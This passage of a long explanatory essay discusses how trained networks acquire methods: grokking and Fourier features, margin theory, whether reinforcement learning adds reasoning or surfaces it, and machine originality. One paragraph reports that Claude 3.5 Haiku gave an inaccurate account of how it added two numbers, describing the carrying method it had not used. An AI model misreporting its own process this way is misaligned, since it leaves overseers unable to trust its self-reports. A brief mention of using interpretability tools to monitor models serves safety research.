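The rules did affect how many neurons carried out the method. To calculate an effective count of these neurons, the researchers added up the strengths of the neurons' outgoing connections, squared the total, and divided it by the sum of the squared strengths. Four neurons with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective count of 16/4 = 4, while strengths of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 4/2 = 2. With ordinary backpropagation and Adam, the first hidden layer had an effective count of about 154 out of 256. When the researchers gave every neuron the same amount of credit, the count rose to about 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

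Neurons that receive little credit probably drop out because weight decay shrinks their weights faster than the credit can rebuild them. The researchers tested this by leaving the credit alone and adjusting only each neuron's weight decay, which spread the work over the layer just as widely. When they switched an already grokked network to equal credit, its neurons began to share the work almost evenly within 300 passes, and its test accuracy stayed above 98%.

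Networks that used nearly all their neurons were more robust when the researchers deleted some at random. Networks with unused neurons learned subtraction faster, in about 640 passes instead of 1,540, largely by using those spare neurons.

In this experiment, the learning rule influenced whether a network found a general method and how many neurons carried it out, but not which method it found. Its role was narrower than in Gao and Jiang's experiment, where SGD and Adam led networks to different labelings. But Sager and colleagues checked the algorithm only for modular addition, and that task's symmetry may favor waves unusually strongly.

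### Why the solution consists of waves

Weight decay explains why a network would give up memorization for a solution with smaller weights, but not why that solution is made of waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves mathematically. A network's margin is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, measured on the sum where that lead is smallest. Larger weights can increase every lead, so a fair comparison fixes their total size. Earlier work proved that if the objective includes a very small penalty on weight size, its best solutions approach the largest possible margin.

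Morwani and colleagues worked out which networks with one hidden layer have that margin. A neuron has one set of weights for each of the two input numbers and one for its output, and each set can be written as a sum of waves. The neuron's average contribution to the correct answer's lead depends on the product of the three wave sizes at each frequency, added up over all frequencies.

This favors neurons that specialize, because a neuron contributes most when it uses one frequency. If all three waves have size 1 at a single frequency, their product is 1. If the neuron instead divides the same total of squared weights equally between two frequencies, each wave has size 0.71. The product at each frequency is then about 0.35, and the two products add up to only 0.71.

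The theorem also implies that a network with the largest margin must use every frequency (three for *p* = 7 and 56 for *p* = 113). Other solutions fit all the sums without this structure, but their margins are smaller. Fitting the data therefore doesn't require waves, but an objective that also includes a tiny penalty on weight size does, at least in the networks the theorem covers.

Those networks are unusual in that their hidden units square their inputs, they train on every possible sum, and their penalty uses a particular measure of weight size. They also need at least 4(*p* − 1) hidden neurons, or 448 for *p* = 113. When the researchers trained such networks, the margins approached the predicted value and almost every neuron used a single frequency. In a more ordinary network with ReLUs and a standard penalty, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of the sum of a typical neuron's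 squared input weights.

Nanda and colleagues had found the waves before the theory explained them. The theory also made new predictions, including the exact margin and the use of every frequency, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of its 56 frequencies. The theory does not predict whether a transformer will learn a clock or a pizza, which frequencies it will use if it uses only some, or when it will grok.

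McCracken and colleagues explain part of the gap. They prove that a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough to give the correct answer a reasonable lead over every other answer. Under their formula, four frequencies have at least an even chance of producing a lead above 0.4 when *p* = 113. For a modulus near 12,769, which is 113 squared, eight are enough for a lead above 0.8. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, which is consistent with the theory.

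They also found that a network with one hidden layer uses all the frequencies when it receives each number as a plain symbol, but only a few when it first learns its own encoding of the numbers or when a second hidden layer is added. They say they do not know why. So even for this simple task, the theory can predict the general form of the method much better than its details.

### Larger models

Explaining the clock took a lot of manual work on a small network that did only one thing. Large language models do many things at once, and their methods may overlap. But some of what researchers learned from small networks carries over. Yildirim cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that pretrained language models develop Fourier features for arithmetic.

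In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes its last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Asking a model to describe its method therefore can't replace examining the network. The researchers said their technique gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

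In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team would put less effort into that goal and more into safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

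A translation of this kind may reveal what a model is considering without showing how it calculates the next step. To explain one discovery, an investigator might need to understand only the parts of the network that contributed to it. But a long proof involves many thousands of steps of computation, while the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a single short sum. Outsiders cannot begin this analysis for the unit distance proof, because OpenAI has not released the model that found it.

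## Testing whether reinforcement learning added the method or brought it out

A language model can acquire a method during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or later, during reinforcement learning. To find out which, an investigator can give the same problems to the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, and check whether it uses the method. If it does, the pretraining data explain the method, and the reward explains only why the trained model uses it so often. The comparison is difficult because a model's answers vary between attempts, and a method may appear once in a hundred attempts or once in a million.

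### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers requires problems and a program that checks final answers, but no worked solutions. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The learning rule then makes the text of the rewarded answers more likely and the text of the others less likely. A popular rule called GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group:

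advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A correct answer therefore has to occur by chance before training can make it more common. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the solution, eight attempts per problem will produce it at least once on about 8% of such problems. If the chance is one in a million, they will produce it on about one such problem in 125,000.

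### Counting successes in many attempts

The usual measure of what a model can do with repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

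Estimating pass@k takes some care. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%. A researcher could draw two answers, observe the success rate *p*, and calculate 1 − (1 − *p*)². This gives 0, 75% or 100%, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average estimate is 62.5%, which is too low. Chen and colleagues instead draw *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* of these answers includes a correct one:

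pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. In the example, the formula gives 0, 100% or 100%, which averages to the correct 75%. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Drawing more than *k* answers makes the estimate less variable. Researchers average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

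A solution that a base model produces with probability 0.01 per sample has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of appearing at least once in 256 samples. For a solution with probability 10⁻⁶, that chance is 0.03%, and a researcher would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it. A researcher with 256 samples would probably conclude that the base model can produce the first solution but not the second, although they differ only in how often they occur.

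A language model gives nearly every text some probability, because its last step assigns a positive probability to every possible next token. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular 1,000-token solution this way is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. The claim that a base model "could already do it" therefore means little without the number of attempts the model was allowed.

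### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

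They also followed a model with 7 billion parameters during training on competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

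The model became far more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve in 256 attempts shrank slightly. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

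Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The results for programming were similar, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

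A correct answer can depend on both method and luck. Yue and colleagues print as a correct example one answer to a problem about a town of 900 people, which asks how many own all four of certain items. The base model set up the right equation, but it wrote 1,924 for a total that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They support this with a test on two problems, in which the base model rated the trained model's answers, token by token, about as likely as its own most typical ones. The test shows that the answers were in a familiar style, but not that the base model would find them. If each token of a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. But many other wordings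 could express the same solution, so the sampling results are better evidence of whether the base model can find it.

For the problems that both models solved, these results suggest tracing the method to the base model's training data, for example with influence functions, and using the reward to explain how often the trained model uses it. But Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions stayed well ahead of its base model even at large *k*. In that case, an investigator would have to look for the method in those solutions and ask where the stronger model got it.

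AlphaGo Zero learned to play from random weights, which shows that reinforcement learning can create methods a model did not start with. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is different because there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves. Random text almost never earns a reward, so a language model needs pretraining to find rewarded answers, and it then explores mostly answers that pretraining made likely.

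### Replies

The paper by Yue and colleagues was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, but it also drew objections. One objection is that the training runs were too short. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) cite work by Mingjie Liu and colleagues as evidence that new abilities can emerge from continued training on challenging problems. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who argue that rewarding correct answers can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would put the trained models ahead at large *k*.

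Another objection is that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how the model was trained beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues on models that had not finished pretraining. Applying reinforcement learning directly to these models improved their results at both small and large *k*. When the models first learned to imitate written solutions, reinforcement learning mainly concentrated their answers on fewer possibilities.

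Comparing models only at large *k* can also hide a big improvement in how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, which its users would notice. If training raises a solution's probability from 2% to 90%, pass@256 on that problem rises only from 99.4% to 100%.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated what reinforcement learning changed in a model's answers, which counting successes doesn't show. They generated text with a base model, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and occasionally substituted tokens from a version they had trained with GRPO. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens matched, they sampled from the base model as usual. Otherwise, they used the trained model's most likely token.

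The models differed at about 4% of positions. Zhang and colleagues tested this hybrid on 120 AIME problems, with 16 answers to each.

| Source of the answer | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.44% | 43.33% |
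| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

The hybrid recovered about 90% of the improvement in pass@1. The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin this way recovered about a third of the improvement. Words such as "Wait" also became much more common after training, often just before the model checked its work. But making the base model write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.48%, so the benefit depends on writing it at the right moment. Most of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, so it is hard to tell from the text which ones mattered.

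These results also bear on the idea that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model, making likely answers more likely. One method sharpens a model without a reward by raising the probability of every whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling. If a correct answer has a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, the correct answer rises to 84%, but if those starting probabilities are swapped, it falls to 16%. Zhang and colleagues tried an approximate version of this method on the AIME problems and found no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. The approximation had trouble with long answers, so this is not a perfect test, but it suggests that the reward added information about which of the base model's tendencies were worth strengthening.

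The 4% figure does not measure reinforcement learning's share of the credit, because every borrowed token changes the text that the base model continues from, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. The base model could carry out almost every step, which suggests that the steps come from pretraining and that the reward helps explain why the answer took one direction rather than another at certain points.

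With more attempts, the hybrid solved more problems than the model it borrowed from. At *k* = 256, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer did no better than the trained model. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but its lead over the base model could be zero. The hybrid ran both models at every position, so it used more computing power per attempt.

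The trained model's choices thus helped on problems that it often failed to solve on its own. It may have failed because its answers were less varied than the hybrid's, though Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They also do not claim that the hybrid found reasoning that the base model could never produce. But the result shows that a trained model's own pass@k can understate what reinforcement learning taught it.

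### Combining skills that a model already has

Ordinary mathematics problems are poor tests of whether a method is new to a model, because nobody can list everything in its pretraining data. Several groups have therefore taught small models artificial skills, withheld some combinations of them, and tested whether reinforcement learning could produce the missing ones.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recall some facts about invented people from memory and to read others in the prompt. A combined question needs both skills. For example, the prompt may name a company's new chief editor, and the model has to remember who the editor's business partner is and what that partner does.

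After supervised training on the separate skills, the model correctly answered 35% of combined questions that used familiar chains of relations, such as business partner followed by occupation, and 24% of those with a relation that had never appeared in a training question. Supervised training directly on combined questions gave 90% on familiar chains, but on chains with unfamiliar relations it gave only 18% according to one of the paper's tables and 8% according to another.

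Reinforcement learning on combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned the two skills separately, even on unfamiliar relations. Models with only one of the skills improved much less. The model trained on the separate skills also stayed ahead of its version before reinforcement learning up to *k* = 512, whereas the model first trained on combined questions lost its advantage by *k* = 32. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new skills when a model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies existing ones.

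"Creates" may be too strong, since the model already answered between a quarter and a third of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning. It had many correct answers to learn from, and it extended what it learned to questions it had almost never answered correctly. Here, the component skills came from the supervised examples, and the ability to combine them reliably came from the reward and the questions used with it.

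In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can be combined to reach 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They removed from the reinforcement learning data every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C or its four-number extensions, such as A/B + C + D. The model learned to use these patterns anyway, starting with A/B + C.

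The base model could already write such expressions, but it very rarely wrote them for puzzles they would solve, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. So reinforcement learning used rewards on other puzzles to teach the model when to use a form it could already write. Searching the pretraining data for A/B + C would turn up many examples of the form, but they wouldn't explain how the model learned when to use it.

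Some combinations were harder to learn than others. In A/(B − C/D), the model has to write the first division sign before working out the three-number expression that follows. Park and colleagues' smallest model was right 61% of the time when it produced division patterns of this shape, compared with 88% for patterns that divide one pair of numbers by another. This limit comes from writing answers from left to right, and examining the reward or the data would not reveal it.

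### When reinforcement learning failed to combine skills

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a less favorable result in June 2026, using arithmetic modulo 11 with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to find either the result of applying a list of operations to a given starting number, or the starting number that led to a given result. If adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, working backward gives 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The researchers first trained the model on supervised examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning or both, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems.

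| Strategies in the supervised examples | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on both strategies used one or the other at random. Reinforcement learning taught them to work forward on the first type of problem and backward on the second. Models trained on only one strategy never developed the other, even though the reward would have favored it. Here both methods came from the supervised examples, and the reward explains when the models used each one.

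The researchers then joined several problems into a chain, so that each answer fed into the next problem. When the supervised examples included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it did not improve accuracy, even though the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result is in tension with earlier work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model two functions separately and found that reinforcement learning could teach it to apply one to the output of the other.

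The failure could have happened because there were no successes to reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a clear case with chains of five operations on strings of text. Under direct reinforcement learning, the model never sampled a correct chain, even with twice as many attempts, so it was never rewarded. After a short period of supervised training on combined examples, some of them imperfect, the model improved steadily. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that rewarding separate skills was not enough to teach a model to combine them.

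### Predicting the outcome from the base model

Qu argues that it is impossible to tell whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities without first examining the base model. *Primitives and Paths* proposes two measurements. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs each component skill when told exactly what to do, scored by its weakest skill. If both are high, reinforcement learning should amplify existing solutions. If only the second is high, the model has to learn to combine its skills. If both are low, it probably needs other training first.

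Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Applying F and then G turns 41725 into 17254 and then 47254. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning on sequences that mixed the operations. Each entry shows pass@1 on new sequences before and after reinforcement learning.

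| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F only, 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

Two of the three models in the first row performed both operations perfectly but learned nothing from reinforcement learning. In the last row, pass@1 began at 0.5% or less, and a few successes were enough to start the improvement.

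Gemma's result in the first row was surprising because Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems had a 64% chance of producing no successes. The test was therefore too small to rule out successes frequent enough to matter in training.

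The models in the last row almost always failed when asked to perform G by itself, yet they used it correctly within some sequences. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly found that a missing skill could be restored through combinations that used it, but not by teaching it in isolation. Testing skills separately may therefore miss skills that a model has. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that measuring component skills improves on counting complete solutions.

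This work resolves part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues' model had many successes to build on, there were none on the five-operation chains, and the outcomes differed accordingly. But the need for some successes follows almost directly from the learning rule, which does not predict how far a model will generalize from them. Qu explained Gemma's improvement only after seeing it. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call new. Someone who considers a one-in-21,000 solution "already there" will say that reinforcement learning amplified it, while someone who would never have seen it in practice will call it new.

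Reinforcement learning can also make a rare method more likely in stages. Suppose a method requires two independent choices, each with a probability of 0.001. Both would occur together about once in a million attempts, so 256 samples would almost certainly miss the method. If easier problems reward the first choice alone, training might raise its probability to 0.5. The two would then occur together about once in 2,000 attempts, and 256 samples would have a 12% chance of including the method. Pretraining would explain each choice, but an explanation of how they came together would also have to include the easier problems and the order of training.

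### From small models to frontier systems

None of these experiments tested a frontier system. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the main composition experiments used models with 7 billion or fewer. Zhang and colleagues' token replacement results were fairly consistent across the model sizes they tried, and an 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern at *k* = 256. But those sizes cover a narrow range, and the problems had short answers that a program could check.

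Any model that learns only from rewards for its final answers should still need occasional successes. The finding that a particular combination was out of reach should not generalize, because a larger base model may produce that combination regularly. Companies can also spend much more on reinforcement learning, reward intermediate steps, or arrange problems so that each success prepares the model for harder ones. Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up may therefore not hold for the systems behind recent mathematical discoveries.

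The length of the task also matters. Suppose a proof has 20 points at which the model must choose the right direction. A base model that chooses correctly half the time at each point will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. A trained model that chooses correctly 97% of the time will complete it in 54% of attempts. On long tasks, modest changes in the probability of each choice can therefore produce what any user would call a new ability, even when the base model could already make every individual choice.

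OpenAI could test the base model behind its unit distance proof on the same problem, but failure would be hard to interpret. Even 10,000 failed attempts would rule out only a success rate above about 0.03%, and the base model might fail because it stops too early rather than because it lacks the idea.

Qu proposes a more informative test, which gives a base model the first part of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. Repeating this with longer parts shows where the difficulty lies. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI could cut off the trained model's reasoning just before and just after the remark that number fields deserve a closer look, then have the base model continue from each point. If the base model often finished the proof from the later point but hardly ever from the earlier one, reinforcement learning would have contributed mainly by making the model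 more likely to reach that idea. If it failed from both, the explanation would also have to cover how the trained model learned to turn the idea into a proof.

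## Whether an explained method is still original

If all the tests described so far succeeded, an investigator could explain how a method arose from the objective, the data, the architecture, the learning rule and chance. Some people would conclude that the system had originated nothing, an objection that predates the electronic computer.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

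She thought people had to know which operations to perform, but not the answer. In another note, she pointed out that the engine could solve a problem nobody had ever worked out. Her remark fits specified procedures well, but it is harder to apply to training. Gatmiry and colleagues knew how to order a computer to train a transformer on sorted lists, but they had not written down either of the sorting algorithms that resulted.

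In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) responded to the objection that a machine never does anything really new by saying that nobody can be sure their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He also rejected the claim that machines can never surprise us, writing that they "take me by surprise with great frequency". He thought people believe this claim because they wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

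Surprise is weak evidence of originality, however, because it can come from the observer's own mistakes. Turing admitted that machines often surprised him because he had calculated carelessly. He also expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, and replied that this would be equally true of a surprise from a person or a book.

Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so Lovelace's view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do seemed strange to him. He also asked how a machine's rules could change if they completely describe its behavior. He answered that the rules of learning stay fixed while other, more temporary rules change. In a neural network, people write the learning rule,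 and training changes the weights.

### A test that depends on ignorance

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned the objection into a test. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) lists the test's three conditions. The system must produce an output, and it must do so by a process it can repeat, not through a hardware fault. Its designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how it produced the output.

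Riedl reports the criticism that nothing can pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone who can build a system could eventually explain what it does. This is right if replaying the training run counts as an explanation, but if the designer has to understand why the output arose, many outputs of large networks already pass.

On that stricter reading, better interpretability would remove creativity. Suppose a team trained a network in 2021 that added numbers with the clock algorithm. The team could not have explained the network's answers until Nanda and colleagues published their analysis in 2023. If the test defines creativity, the network stopped being creative that year, even though its weights had not changed. Two identical networks could also differ in creativity because only one belonged to a team with good tools.

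A defender could treat the test as evidence of originality instead of a definition of it. If competent designers cannot explain an output, they probably did not write it in by hand, which is useful to know about a program that tells stories. But a trained network can easily produce an output that nobody understands, and a mistake of this kind can pass the test as easily as a discovery.

In an interview published as Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord accepted that the developers of systems like AlphaGo do not know how those systems produce their results, which satisfies one of his criteria. He still denied that AlphaGo was a real contender, because an algorithm for perfect Go exists and people could follow it given enough time and energy. He said a novel of the right sort would impress him more.

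This reply addresses whether the task is solvable in principle, not how AlphaGo found its move. Also, if a task is too easy to count whenever such an algorithm exists, then no mathematician's proof is original. A program that listed all possible formal proofs in order of length would eventually reach the unit distance proof, for example.

### Does the novelty belong to the designers?

Other critics accept that something new appeared but credit the system's makers with the originality. The software architect Brendan Dixon argues this about AlphaGo's move 37 in Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* (2019). He says AlphaGo chose the move as it chose its ordinary moves, on the basis of its training, and that people were surprised only because nobody can predict what a complex program will do. He concludes that the creative initiative "resides entirely in the DeepMind team", who had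 the idea of letting AlphaGo learn by playing against itself.

AlphaGo's designers deserve credit for the originality of what they wrote into it and of the training method they devised. They supplied the outcomes of ladders, for example, so the program's knowledge of ladders was largely theirs. But they had not worked out that move 37 was good, and David Silver had to look up the program's calculations to see how it had rated the move. It also matters little that AlphaGo chose all its moves by the same process, since a mathematician uses the same brain to write a shopping list and to find a proof.

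Designers can understand a training method well but know little about what it produces. Lillicrap and Kording note that a few equations can describe a network's architecture, objective and learning rule. But researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the compressed versions. Most of the information in such a network comes from the photographs, so its designers did not already know it.

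The sorting experiment raises another difficulty for Dixon. The designers contributed the same things to all 100 networks, but only 26 learned the algorithm that works on longer lists, so the designers' contribution cannot explain why those 26 did better. The random starting weights can explain it, but nobody would call random numbers creative. Identifying what caused the difference therefore does not establish who or what was original.

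The most common reply to the designer argument is that human discoveries have causes too. A mathematician's proof depends on genes, teachers, books and chance conversations, and listing these would not make it less new. Unless Dixon can give a reason to stop at the designers, crediting DeepMind's team with the originality of move 37 because their work caused it would also mean crediting the team's ideas to their teachers, and so on until nobody has originated anything.

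Lillicrap and Kording also compare networks with brains, and suspect that the rules by which a brain develops and learns are far simpler than the resulting brain. Human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits, most of which have nothing to do with the brain, so a human Go player's knowledge, like a network's, must come largely from experience.

### Where the comparison with people may fail

Human and machine discoveries may both have causes and still differ in other ways. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* separates creativity judged by a system's outputs from creativity judged by the process behind them. It finds some creativity in the outputs of agents built on language models, but says the agents lack key parts of the creative process. The disputed parts include understanding, intention and the choice of a problem.

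Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judges AlphaGo by the standards psychologists apply to animals. Its play is novel, surprising and valuable. For example, it introduced a sequence that crawls along the second line from the edge, which a Go proverb calls "the route to defeat". Psychologists also ask how an animal reached its solution, looking for an ability to work through possible actions before trying them and for general knowledge that transfers to new situations, such as knowing that a wire bends.

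Halina regards AlphaGo's tree search as a form of the first ability. But AlphaGo's knowledge is limited to Go, so it lacks the second. Halina concludes only that AlphaGo reaches its results differently from animals, not that it is uncreative. AlphaZero later learned three games with nearly the same algorithm, but people supplied each game's rules and trained a separate network for each, so this was not the kind of transfer Halina describes.

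More systems would qualify under a less demanding account of understanding. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says that a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions without memorizing the cases. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree and argues that current networks often have some, but in poorly connected fragments. On this account, a network that adds with the clock algorithm would plausibly understand only modular addition.

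In *Machine creativity*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2016) argues that a creative person has to know the usual approach and deliberately depart from it, so someone who breaks a rule of grammar through ignorance has only made a mistake. He thinks ordinary chess programs fail this test. He thinks AlphaGo passed it because its policy network estimated that a human had a one in ten thousand chance of playing move 37.

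AlphaGo did have information about what people usually play. But its low estimate of the chance that a person would play the move made its search less likely to try it, and its objective did not reward unusual play, so "deliberately" seems too strong. Albert Silver's reasoning also implies that AlphaGo Zero could not be creative, because it had no model of human play. That is an odd result, since AlphaGo Zero discovered for itself much of what AlphaGo had copied from human games.

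The philosopher Berys Gaut requires a creative act to have flair as well as originality and value, and rejects AI creativity on that basis. Flair requires purpose and judgment, and excludes lucky accidents and mechanical search. Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, replies that AI could have flair. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, grants that AI may produce new and valuable things, but argues that current models lack agency and curiosity (a motivation to seek knowledge).

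These objections assume that creativity requires an agent. *Creativity, Agency, and AI* explains the usual reasoning, which is that agency requires intentional action, which requires mental states, which machines may not have. It argues that whether this makes AI creativity impossible is less clear than it looks. Currie and Turner, in *Creativity Without Agency*, use examples from evolution to explore ways of denying that creativity requires an agent who deserves praise or blame. On such a view, Sims's evolved creatures might count as creative products even though nothing in the process intended them.

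Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and OpenAI's staff gave it to the model. Choosing a good question is a large part of research, and the model did not do it. Its answer can still be original. Guth and Katz also solved a problem that Erdős had posed, and nobody thinks less of their method for that. OpenAI's model also proved a lower bound about lists that apparently nobody had asked for, but only as a step toward a result people wanted.

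### Do learned systems only interpolate?

Many critics say that a trained network merely interpolates, or fills in the gaps between its training examples. What this implies about how new its outputs are depends on how we measure "between".

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a standard geometric definition of interpolation. A new example is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and an extrapolation if it lies outside. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

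By this definition, interpolation almost never happens when each example consists of many numbers. Suppose we draw 99 training examples and one new example from the same source. For any single measurement, the new value lies between the lowest and highest training values 98% of the time. With 100 independent measurements, it lies within all 100 ranges only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). Being inside the hull requires more than lying within every range, so the chance of interpolation is even lower.

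Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, the number of training examples needed is around 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, which is about 11 trillion at *d* = 100. They also examined the internal features that a trained image network computes for small photographs. When they used 10 of the 512 features, 92% of new photographs were inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 21% with 20 features and to zero with 30. They conclude that deployed networks are nearly always extrapolating.

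Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the hull has to be drawn in the right space. On a clock face, for example, two o'clock is between one and three along the rim but off the straight line that joins them. It is outside the hull of the training data even if those data include the other eleven hours. If we instead describe each hour by a single number, its position along the rim, two o'clock is between one and three and therefore inside the hull.

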